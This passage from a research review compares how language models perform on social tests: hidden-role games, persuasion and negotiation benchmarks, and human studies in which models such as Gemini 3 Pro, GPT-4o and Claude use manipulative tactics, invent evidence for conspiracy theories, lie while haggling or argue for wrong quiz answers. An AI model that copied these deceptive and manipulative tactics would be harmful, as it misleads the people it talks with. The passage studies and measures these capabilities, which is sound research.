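Hidden-role games supplied 43% of the competitive plays, which partly explains why their ranking matches the overall one. The correlation of 0.88 between hidden-role games and social strategy games is more informative. Both families involve free conversation followed by votes, so a shared skill is plausible. However, scores in both also closely track MMLU-Pro scores, and controlling for MMLU-Pro reduces the correlation to about 0.6, which is too low to be significant with ten models.

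The economic games rank the models in an order almost unrelated to the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.04. Random error alone doesn't explain this. When He and colleagues split the economic results into random halves, the two rankings agreed well enough to allow a correlation of about 0.82. Still, only GPT-5-mini has a score clearly different from the rest in these two games. The other nine models are within 64 points of each other, so their order is uncertain.

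The researchers also labelled each game with the skills it requires. Ratings on the five persuasion games and the five negotiation games have a correlation of 0.26, even though two games count towards both. This is weak evidence of separate skills, because the nine models below GPT-5-mini are within 27 points of each other in negotiation, and such small differences limit how strongly negotiation ratings can correlate with any others.

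Some wins had little to do with skill. In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word, while one player who already knows it tries to help without being noticed. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, ranked first because it asked such poor questions that the insider usually had to name the word, which made the insider easy to spot. In games where someone found the word, its players caught the insider 76% of the time, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini's players.

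A model's rank can also depend on how a test is scored. In SocialGym's Bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split ten tokens, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. GPT-5-mini accepted 81% of offers that gave it less than half, while GPT-4o accepted 22%. Accepting such an offer earns a few tokens but lets the opponent get further ahead, and SocialGym's score depends only on who finishes with more. GPT-4o won 76% of its games and GPT-5-mini won 56%. Accepting would look much better if the test counted tokens instead of wins, so two tests of the same game could rank these models differently.

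### Deceiving and detecting deception

He and colleagues tested ten models on six hidden-role games and rated each model separately on the two sides of each game. In Resistance, loyal players try to keep hidden spies out of their missions. GPT-5-mini had the highest loyal-side rating, 1296, but ranked in the middle as a spy, with 1076. Qwen2.5-3B also ranked in the middle as a spy, with 1050, but came last on the loyal side, with 603. A model's two ratings differed by more than 100 points in 37 of the 60 pairings of model and game.

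The rules cause some of these differences. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word and has to blend in with those who do. Even when everyone moves at random, that player has a 200-point advantage. Resistance is balanced under random play, so the differences there come from the models. A spy has to hide only one fact, while loyal players must remember past votes, draw conclusions and agree on a team, which may be why weaker models find the loyal side harder.

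A model that keeps a secret in one part of a game can also reveal it in another. In Chameleon, players first give a one-word clue and then discuss whom they suspect. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as their clue. But in the discussion, GPT-5-mini said it in 70% of games and GPT-4o in 96%, usually while explaining how the other players' clues fitted.

The best evidence in SocialGym of a social ability that general capability can't explain comes from keeping secrets. He and colleagues compared how well models kept secrets with their scores on FANToM, a benchmark that asks what each person in a conversation knows and believes. Models that did well on FANToM were less likely to give away the secret in Chameleon's clues (a correlation of 0.85) or in the discussions of Spyfall, a similar game about a secret location (0.91). Keeping secrets correlated less strongly with two benchmarks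 of general knowledge and reasoning (0.34 to 0.51). Controlling for MMLU-Pro would leave both FANToM correlations at roughly 0.8 or higher. They calculated many correlations from the same ten models, so a few could be high by chance, but similar results in two games make that less likely.

### Nine persuasion tests and fifteen models

SocialGym has few games about changing someone's mind. In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) compared nine published persuasion tests by adapting them to a common setup and running them on fifteen models, from Llama 3.2 3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee wherever a test needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge. The last column gives each test's rank correlation with general capability, measured as the average of scores on MMLU-Pro and an instruction-following test.

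| Test | The model's task | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win agreement with an opinion on a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the persuadee to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
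| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant persuadee into a harmless request | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the persuadee of a false answer | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer among three agents | Not calculated |

Mislead Debate gave unstable results, partly because the researchers had limited the length of its messages, so they left it out of most of the analysis. Among the other eight tests, the average correlation was 0.25 and the highest for any pair was 0.73. Random error isn't the main reason the correlations are low, since each test gave similar rankings on each half of its items, and correcting for the remaining noise raised the average only to 0.29.

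With only fifteen models, though, the average correlation is uncertain, with a range from 0.00 to 0.50. Most of the agreement came from weaker models, as the smallest models usually ranked near the bottom on every test. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own computers and 0.00 among the five strongest models. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but there is no sign that the tests agree on which of the strongest models is most persuasive.

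Model rankings can differ even within a single test. Reduce Meat has two simulated persuadees, one easy to persuade and one hard. The fifteen models' rankings with the two persuadees had a correlation of −0.30, so models that did better with one tended to do worse with the other. Each ranking is based on only 40 conversations per model, so some of this difference may be noise.

The clearest pattern was a split between honest persuasion and manipulation. Five of the eight tests can be passed by honest argument, and model rankings on those five had an average correlation of 0.56 with each other. The other three, MakeMeSay, MakeMePay and False Claim, require manipulation. Their rankings had an average correlation of 0.03 with each other and 0.06 with the first five. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the first five tests and among the bottom two on all three manipulation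 tests.

This split is uncertain. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, such as by subject, scoring method or length of conversation, and the best of eighteen will often look good by chance. After they corrected for this, no grouping was significant. Benign Request also doesn't fit neatly on either side of the split, because its instructions include fifteen manipulative strategies the model can use, even though the request itself is harmless.

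An earlier comparison, which Dementaviciute and colleagues cite, measured how often six models manipulated others in six simulated environments. The models' rankings also barely agreed across environments, with an average rank correlation of 0.055. This result concerns the models' propensity to manipulate, whereas most of the nine tests measure how well an attempt works.

### Ability and willingness

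Capable models often did badly at manipulation because they refused to try, and Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero. Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and, like OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, nearly every round of MakeMePay. Leaving out refusals and empty replies raised the average correlation between the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.34.

Models also refused in ways that software can miss. In False Claim, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never declined openly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of defending it. The combined rate of both kinds of refusal ranged from 12% for LG's EXAONE 4.0.1 to 84% for Claude Fable 5.1. How often a model refused largely determined its rank.

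The researchers then scored only the paragraphs that defended the false claim. GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the persuadee with 91% of them, compared with 63% for the median model. The average correlation between False Claim and the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. The models that refused most often were apparently among the best at deceiving when they complied. But they may have complied mainly on the easier questions, which would make them look better than they are.

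Controlling for general capability lowered the overall average correlation between tests from 0.25 to 0.15, and some pairs changed more. The correlation between Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat fell from 0.56 to −0.01, so the original correlation may have come entirely from capability. The correlation between Reduce Meat and False Claim rose from −0.11 to 0.39, because capable models did well on Reduce Meat but tended to refuse False Claim.

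Dementaviciute and colleagues conclude that persuasion scores mix a model's ability to persuade with its willingness to do so, and that a single score does little to predict performance on other tasks. Their results support this for simulated persuadees. Every test that needed a persuadee or judge used the same one, which should have made the rankings agree more than they would have in the original studies.

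### Different strengths behind one negotiation ranking

Negotiation tests also rank models differently, and refusals can't explain much of this because few models refuse to haggle over a price. In PieArena, Zhu and colleagues had thirteen models compete in three negotiations. One was about the price of a contractor's work. The other two, over a job offer and a licence for an invention, involved several terms. Part of the payment for the licence depended on regulators' approval.

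The models' rankings on the price and on the two contracts have a correlation of 0.33, below the roughly 0.56 needed for significance with thirteen models. The correlation between the rankings on the two contracts is no higher, at 0.22. Many of the models had similar scores, so chance could have changed their order. But some differences are too large to be due to chance, as the table shows for six of the thirteen models.

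| Model | Rank on price | Rank on contracts | Joint value with a copy of itself | Correct calculations | Lies per 100 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 4 | 96% | 99.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 2 | 84% | 80.0% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3 | 8 | 92% | 100% | 34 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 7 | 95% | 94.6% | 40 |
| Grok 3 | 9 | 3 | 85% | 15.3% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 1 | 80% | 83.0% | 27 |

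The joint value is the value that two copies of the same model created together in a separate job negotiation, as a share of the most they could have created. Pairs of business students averaged 87%. Claude Opus 4.5 took the largest share of the surplus when it negotiated contracts with other models, but two copies of it created less value than the students did. Across the thirteen models, joint value correlates only 0.25 with skill at claiming value in a very similar job negotiation, so a model that is good at claiming value is not necessarily good at creating it.

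Arithmetic mattered surprisingly little. Grok 3 came third on the contracts although it correctly calculated a deal's value only 15% of the time, while GPT-5.2 never miscalculated and came eighth. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro captured almost equal shares of the surplus overall, 55.3% and 54.7%, but Gemini 3 Pro lied more than twice as often.

Zhu and colleagues used a language model to count the lies and checked a sample of its judgements against people's. In the contract negotiations, lying more than the other side was associated with a slightly larger share of the surplus, about 1.9 percentage points for a typical difference in lying, but the study doesn't show that the lies caused the gain. Lying also depended on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told 23 lies per 100 messages in the contract negotiations and 50 when only the price was at stake, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers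 are hard to check.

GPT-5's results against people also varied. It took 60% of the surplus when it haggled with business students over a small property, but 46% when it negotiated a job offer with them, which was not significantly different from an even split. The students had received coaching on negotiations with several terms just before the job offer task, so the difference may reflect their preparation as much as the task.

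### Predicting a reaction and choosing an argument

Being able to predict how someone will react to an argument should help a persuader choose a good one. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on 200 discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. A poster who changes their mind awards a mark called a delta.

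In one test, the model read the author's post and two replies, and had to pick the reply that had earned a delta. In the other, it read the post and one reply, and had to predict the author's next belief, emotion and intention from four options each. The first tests whether a model can recognise a persuasive reply, and the second whether it can predict a reaction. Zamani and colleagues call picking a reply "behavioral intelligence", but neither test measures skill at persuading, because no model wrote an argument.

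| Model | Picked the persuasive reply | Predicted belief | Predicted emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76% | 80.5% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 83% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71% | 60% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 69% | 74% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 62% | 80% | 40% |

Scores for picking the persuasive reply and predicting beliefs correlate at about 0.5 across the study's twelve models, with Qwen's optional reasoning switched off. This is higher than most of the correlations between persuasion tests, but it is not statistically significant with so few models. Gemma 3 27B was nearly as good as Claude Sonnet 4.6 at picking replies but much worse at predicting beliefs.

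DeepSeek-V4-Pro predicted beliefs better than DeepSeek-V3.2 but picked replies worse. The difference in picking replies could be chance, because with 200 discussions each accuracy has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. A model could also pick well without understanding the author, because the successful replies were on average 56% longer than the unsuccessful ones, and choosing the longer reply might have worked fairly often.

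### Does a general factor reach social tasks?

Scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities correlate far more strongly than scores on these social tests do. In an analysis of 156 models and ten general benchmarks published in March 2026, a single factor explained 75% of the variance in scores. This factor is one number per model, chosen to predict the model's scores on all ten benchmarks as well as possible. A model's scores on a few of those benchmarks would therefore allow a good guess at the rest.

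By a rough calculation, one factor explains much less of the variance in the eight reliable persuasion tests than in the ten other tests. If every pair of k tests has the same correlation r, one factor explains (1 + (k − 1)r) / k of the variance. For the ten tests, 75% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.72. For the eight persuasion tests, a correlation of 0.25 corresponds to about 34%, compared with 12.5% for eight unrelated tests. The comparison is approximate because the models differ, the persuasion figure uses ranks instead of scores, and the correlations between persuasion tests were far from equal.

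The general benchmarks included few social tasks, if any, so we can't tell from the 75% whether the same factor extends to bargaining or persuasion. On the social tests, general capability predicted success well when a model had to win agreement with an opinion (0.90) or find hidden opponents through conversation (0.81). But it did not predict success in the economic games (−0.05), and the most capable models did badly at defending false claims.

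The result for false claims understates how broadly the factor applies, because it reflects capable models' refusals. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only attempts where the models complied, the ranking followed general capability. The factor may therefore predict the ability to manipulate even where it doesn't predict the scores. Refusals can't explain the results of the economic games, but with only two games and nine closely matched models, a real link could easily have gone unnoticed.

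Greater capability may also help mainly by preventing basic mistakes. In an earlier study of political messages, cited by Dementaviciute and colleagues, the advantage of larger models mostly disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether a message was coherent and stayed on topic. This would explain why results agree across persuasion tests for weak models, which make such mistakes, but not for the strongest ones, which rarely do. General benchmark scores may therefore be least useful for predicting persuasion in the strongest models, which are the ones that most release decisions concern.

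To find out how broad the factor is, researchers would need to give many models both general and social tests, and record refusals separately from failed attempts. If the social scores still correlated after the general factor was removed, that would be evidence of a shared social skill. Fifteen models are too few to settle this, and the fifteen that Dementaviciute and colleagues tested ranged from a 3-billion-parameter model to frontier models, so they were bound to differ greatly in general capability.

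## Does persuasion carry over between subjects, audiences and outcomes?

A language model that can persuade people on one subject can usually persuade them on others, but the size of the effect varies widely. In the broadest test of a single model, Akbulut and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro had large effects on how people divided an imaginary investment and small or no effects on their choice of food supplement. Differences between the experiments, rather than in the model's ability, probably explain some of that gap. Opinions and actions can also respond to different kinds of argument. Models that are free to lie can promote false beliefs about as well as they correct them.

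### One model, three subjects

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies, one on each of three subjects in each of three countries (Britain, the United States and India). Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after either talking with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges or turning over six information cards. Both the cards and the model favoured one side. The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In about half of them, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the rest, they instead told it not to invent information or deceive.

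The tasks differed by subject:

- **Public policy:** participants considered a policy in their own country, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a civic group.
- **Finance:** participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to consult a financial adviser and invest a small extra bonus, which they believed might double, stay the same or halve.
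- **Health:** participants chose between two supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation. One was stronger but had more side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The civic groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, which the researchers explained at the end.

The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. If participants started out neutral or leaning towards the persuader's side, their belief counted as strengthened when they moved at least halfway from their starting point to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. If they started on the other side, their belief counted as flipped when they crossed the midpoint.

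Results are odds ratios, which compare the model with the cards. A ratio of 1 means the model did no better than the cards. In finance, 316 people strengthened their belief after talking with the model told to manipulate and 328 did not, so the odds were 316 / 328 = 0.96. With the cards, the odds were 99 / 489 = 0.20, which gives an odds ratio of about 4.8. An odds ratio exaggerates the difference in rates, which here were 49% and 17%.

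The table gives all the odds ratios, with those clearly different from 1 in bold.

| Outcome | Model's instructions | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Manipulate | **1.46** | **4.76** | 1.04 |
| Strengthened belief | Goal only | **1.39** | **3.53** | **0.73** |
| Flipped belief | Manipulate | **2.10** | **3.44** | **1.42** |
| Flipped belief | Goal only | **1.83** | **3.05** | 0.79 |
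| Commitment in principle | Manipulate | **1.34** | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Commitment in principle | Goal only | **1.25** | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Commitment of money | Manipulate | 1.25 | **1.52** | 1.16 |
| Commitment of money | Goal only | 1.25 | **1.38** | 1.02 |

The model's effects on beliefs and money were largest in finance and smallest in health. But the model clearly increased commitments in principle only in public policy, where that meant signing the petition. In health, the model given only a goal strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

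### How much of the gap is ability?

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results in any one of the three domains don't strongly predict results in the others, and that developers should test models in each domain where people are likely to use them. The advice is sensible, but the gap between domains doesn't directly measure the model's ability.

| Outcome | Persuader | Public policy | Finance | Health |
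|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |
| Strengthened belief | Model, goal only | 55% | 42% | 50% |
| Strengthened belief | Model told to manipulate | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Flipped belief | Cards | 31% | 35% | 46% |
| Flipped belief | Model, goal only | 46% | 62% | 41% |
| Flipped belief | Model told to manipulate | 49% | 65% | 55% |

When told to manipulate, the model strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance. It looks weaker in health only because the health cards it was compared with were so effective. Those cards were written as enthusiastic or disappointed reviews from a focus group, such as one from a user who was "out cold in 15 minutes". The finance cards summarised market analysts' views, and Akbulut and colleagues suggest participants may have found the reviews more appealing.

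The rule for counting a belief as strengthened may also have been harder to meet in finance. Someone who put 60% of the money in one fund had to raise that to 80% to count, but even an investor who accepts the argument has good reason to keep some money in the other fund. People rating a policy or a supplement don't have the same need to hedge.

The cards can't explain the whole gap, though, because they flipped about as many beliefs in finance as in public policy, while the model flipped 65% in finance and 49% in public policy. This difference may also have more to do with the participants than with the model, since many people already had views about the policies but nobody had heard of the two funds before the study.

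The financial commitments are even harder to compare. Donating to a civic group costs the participant money, but investing a bonus might increase it. With only the cards, 52% of participants invested, while 12% donated and 10% paid for a supplement trial. A donation counted only if it supported the persuader's side, but an investment counted regardless of which fund the participant preferred, so someone who rejected the model's advice and then invested would have counted as a success.

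Gemini 3 Pro may also have argued less well about health. Participants who talked with the version given only a goal rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5 in health, 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in public policy. They also found it most repetitive in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its safeguards on medical topics may have kept it close to the information in its instructions. It may also have had little to add because the supplements didn't exist, whereas the policies were real and general knowledge about investing applies to an invented fund. Testing the model on real treatments, with and without its safeguards, would help separate these explanations.

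Another problem with calling the domains poor predictors of one another is that other models might also do worse in health than in finance and still rank in the same order in each domain. Researchers would have to give several models the same three tasks to find out.

### More manipulation, similar results

Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to look for eight manipulative tactics in Gemini 3 Pro's replies about public policy. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for manipulation and in 8.8% when they gave Gemini only a goal. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and attacks on an out-group were the most common.

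The version that manipulated more than three times as often as the other was hardly more successful. It strengthened 56% of beliefs, compared with 55% for the other version, and flipped 49%, compared with 46%. About 40% of participants signed the petition after talking with it, compared with 39% for the other version, and about 15% donated in both cases. None of these differences was statistically significant.

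Instructions to manipulate made a significant difference in three of twelve comparisons across the three domains. They increased the number of strengthened beliefs in finance and health, and the number of flipped beliefs in health. But the researchers didn't count manipulative tactics in those two domains, so they can't tell whether the tactics caused the increases. The prompt that only gave the model a goal also banned it from inventing information, while the prompt that told it to manipulate did not. In health, where the model had few facts to use, freedom to invent some may have mattered more than appeals to fear or guilt.

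When the model appealed to fear or guilt, participants were less likely to change their minds or act. They were more likely to change their minds when it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations don't show what effect each tactic had. The model might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

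The count of tactics is also imprecise. The model that counted them was correct on about 95% of clear examples but only 57% of a set of difficult ones. Errors like these would make any real link between the tactics and their effects look weaker than it is.

Still, it is hard to attribute most of the persuasion in public policy to manipulation. About nine in ten replies from the version given only a goal contained none of the eight tactics, and that version persuaded almost as many people. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effect of ordinary argument. A developer who measured only changes of mind therefore wouldn't know whether manipulation had caused them.

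### Different audiences

Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. Indian participants were more willing to make commitments about health and public policy, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs on those subjects.

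These comparisons combine people who talked with the model and people who read the cards, so they show that outcomes differed between countries, but not that the model was more persuasive in one than in another. The same difference would appear if, for example, Indian participants donated more often whether they had talked with the model or read the cards. To isolate the model's effect, the researchers would need to compare the gap between these two groups across countries. The policies and the value of the bonus also differed between countries.

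Within one country, persuasion seems to carry over fairly well between audiences. In the contest between AI models and expert human persuaders in Britain, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models led on all ten political issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. They also divided participants in 14 ways, such as by demographic group or political outlook, and the models had a significant lead in 45 of the 49 resulting groups. The lead was 8.7 points among people who started out fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 points among those who were already fairly favourable, though the latter had less room to move.

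Costello and colleagues looked for the same kind of differences among Americans discussing conspiracy theories. They estimated the gap between what a person would believe after a model argued for a theory and after it argued against it. The gap was 17.5 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to move and 39.1 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI moved further in both directions, and frequent users of AI moved less. Political identity, religiosity, race and age had no reliable association with susceptibility. The subject mattered more than most of these traits, since the gap was 38.7 points for the theory that the September 11 attacks were an inside job and 18.3 for theories about Area 51.

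### Opinions and actions

A model that changes what people think may not be equally good at changing what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested both with 14,779 British adults in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. Models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to persuade participants to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, the conversations increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

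The versions that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that gained the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment. Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for signatures, raising them by 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the others raised them by 23.7 points.

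How much participants felt they had learned correlated strongly with the effect on attitudes (0.87 in the first experiment) but not with the effect on signing (−0.15). One likely reason is that attitudes changed mostly among participants who didn't already support the petition, while the increase in signing came mostly from those who did. People who already agree don't need more facts, but they may need a push to act. When Claude raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, the facts it gave were about what a donation achieves, not whether the cause was good.

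The low correlations are weaker evidence against a link between attitudes and signing than they appear. Because all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, a real link would be hard to detect in eight or fifteen data points. Still, the results show that a ranking based on attitudes can't safely replace one based on actions.

In the Gemini 3 Pro study, the belief and action outcomes were linked by design. Participants saw only a petition that matched their final view, so they could sign for the model's side only if they ended up on it. If everyone who began neutral or on the persuader's side finished on that side, about 77% of participants ended on the side of the model told to manipulate, compared with 69% for the cards. That difference alone would have produced about 12% more signatures, and the actual increase was 20%. So more than half of the model's apparent effect on action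 may reflect its effect on beliefs.

All these actions took place in paid studies and required little of participants. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had far less effect in everyday use, even on opinions.

### What an average across studies hides

Researchers often combine separate experiments to estimate how persuasive models are in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled twelve results from seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and covered politics, health, propaganda and a quiz.

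The average difference in persuasiveness between the models and the humans was g = 0.02. Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, a g of 0.02 would be half a point in the models' favour. The margin of error ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so the models and the humans were about equally persuasive on average, though this doesn't mean that the models had no effect.

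That average covers very different results. Hölbling and colleagues report heterogeneity, or I², of 76%. To see what this means, take each result's distance from the average, divide it by that result's margin of error (strictly, its standard error), square it, and add up the squares to get Q. If the twelve results differed only by chance, Q would be about 11, one less than the number of results. In its simplest form,

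I² = (Q − 11) / Q,

so a Q of 44 gives 33 / 44 = 75%. An I² of 76% therefore means that about three-quarters of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments. It doesn't measure how large those differences are, because in very big studies even small ones stand out from chance.

The figure also doesn't show which differences mattered. The experiments varied in subject, model, length of conversation and outcome, and none of the factors that Hölbling and colleagues tested separately was significant. A formula that combined model, subject and type of conversation explained 82% of the variation between studies, but it had six adjustable numbers for only twelve results, so it could have fitted them well by chance. It also implied that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 models when the other factors were equal, which is implausible.

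The average also depends on which studies are included. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar question using an AI system that finds and combines studies by itself. The system estimated a g of 0.143, with heterogeneity of 88%, from 20 results in eight studies. Five of the eight were also in the earlier analysis. The earlier analysis's lead author judged one of the other three irrelevant because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them.

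The 2025 average is now out of date. Hölbling and colleagues stopped searching for studies in May 2025, and the studies they included tested models from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since beaten elite debaters in text conversations. The variation between settings will probably remain true for longer than the average.

### Arguing for truths and for falsehoods

Models persuade largely by supplying factual claims, so they might argue better for true conclusions, which have more evidence behind them. Costello and colleagues tested this in four experiments. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued for or against the theory. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false.

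The first three experiments used GPT-4o, and the fourth used newer models. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and how often each model tried to promote the theory when told to.

| Model | Increase when promoting | Decrease when debunking | Tried to promote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 97% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 85% |
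| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88% |

The researchers allowed the models to invent evidence, except in the truthful version. When invention was allowed, both standard GPT-4o and the version without safeguards promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them. Removing the safeguards made little difference because standard GPT-4o would already promote conspiracy theories. Participants rated GPT-4o's arguments as stronger and more informative when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one.

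The fourth model in the last experiment, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory when told to promote it, and lowered belief in it by 14 points. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. Because GPT-5.2 was usually unwilling to promote the theory, this result doesn't show how well it could mislead people if it tried.

Of the other three models, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best at promoting theories and the worst at debunking them, and Gemini 3 Pro was the opposite. With three models and margins of error of about three to six points, this reversal could easily be chance. But the experiment gives no sign that the best debunker is also the best at spreading falsehoods.

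Telling GPT-4o to be truthful made it less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, and belief fell by 14 points on average in those conversations. When it did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of the effect of the standard version. It could still mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Debunking lost little or none of its effect, presumably because accurate evidence already supported it.

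Debunking also had some advantages that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model debunked a theory, compared with 7% when it promoted one. After a later conversation corrected the false claims, people believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after debunking and rose by about 9 after promotion by Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect.

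A quiz gives a cleaner comparison because every question has a right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid participants to answer ten two-option questions. Some participants worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. The persuader argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The table shows how many answers were correct.

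| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2% of answers right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 points when it was deceptive. Deception had more room to change accuracy, because only about 30% of answers were wrong to begin with. Truthful persuasion corrected the equivalent of 41% of those wrong answers, while deceptive persuasion spoiled the equivalent of 22% of the answers that would have been right.

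Claude's lead over human persuaders was larger when it was deceiving. Participants chose the answer Claude argued for 10.3 percentage points more often than the answer a human argued for when both were deceptive, and 3.5 points more often when both were truthful. In a follow-up, DeepSeek-V3 was significantly more persuasive than people only when it was deceiving, although the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment. Both models date from 2024, so these effect sizes are a poor guide to what current models can do.

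As the quiz went on, participants became less likely to follow Claude's wrong answers, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, but their willingness to follow its right answers didn't fall significantly. When participants stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they afterwards followed its advice 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. With human persuaders, this drop was almost zero. A test with a single question would have missed these declines and made Claude's skill at deception look more durable than it was.

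## Can simulated listeners stand in for people?

Language models are poor substitutes for human listeners when researchers want to learn which arguments persuade people, or by how much. Eight models judged whether arguments from an online forum would change the reader's mind, and their answers matched the real readers' only slightly more often than chance. In other tests, simulated customers and house sellers gave in more easily than real ones. Simulations can still help researchers choose what to test on people.

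### Why researchers use models as listeners

Testing on people is slow and expensive. The conversations in the contest between AI models and expert human persuaders took roughly 4,400 hours of participants' time, while software can run thousands of simulated conversations at once.

Researchers can also reset a model and replay the same negotiation, as Bergemann and colleagues did, but they can't make a person unhear an argument. Reinforcement learning often relies on comparing repeated attempts at the same negotiation.

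There are also ethical reasons to use simulated listeners. Han, Liu and You (2026), who trained small models to persuade other models in *ToMAP*, discourage persuasion experiments that hide the AI's identity from participants, because the change of opinion could be irreversible. Training a persuader on people would also expose them to the many bad or dishonest arguments it tries while learning.

For results to apply to people, a simulated listener must respond to the same tactics as people, change its mind by similar amounts, and produce the same ranking of persuaders. A test that only ranks models could still work with a listener who is twice as easy to persuade as a person, as long as this helps every model equally. Differences between the listener and people matter more in training, because a persuader will learn any tactic that works on the listener, including one that people would ignore.

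### Models and people reading the same arguments

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) uses discussions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, as Zamani and colleagues did. It pairs 3,016 replies that had changed the poster's view with unsuccessful replies to the same posts. Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged each reply separately.

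Half of the replies had succeeded, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right 54% to 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

For GPT-5.5, the best model, this is (0.589 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.178. The models agreed more with one another, with kappas from 0.19 to 0.55. Using several models as listeners would therefore not remove the error, because they share much of it.

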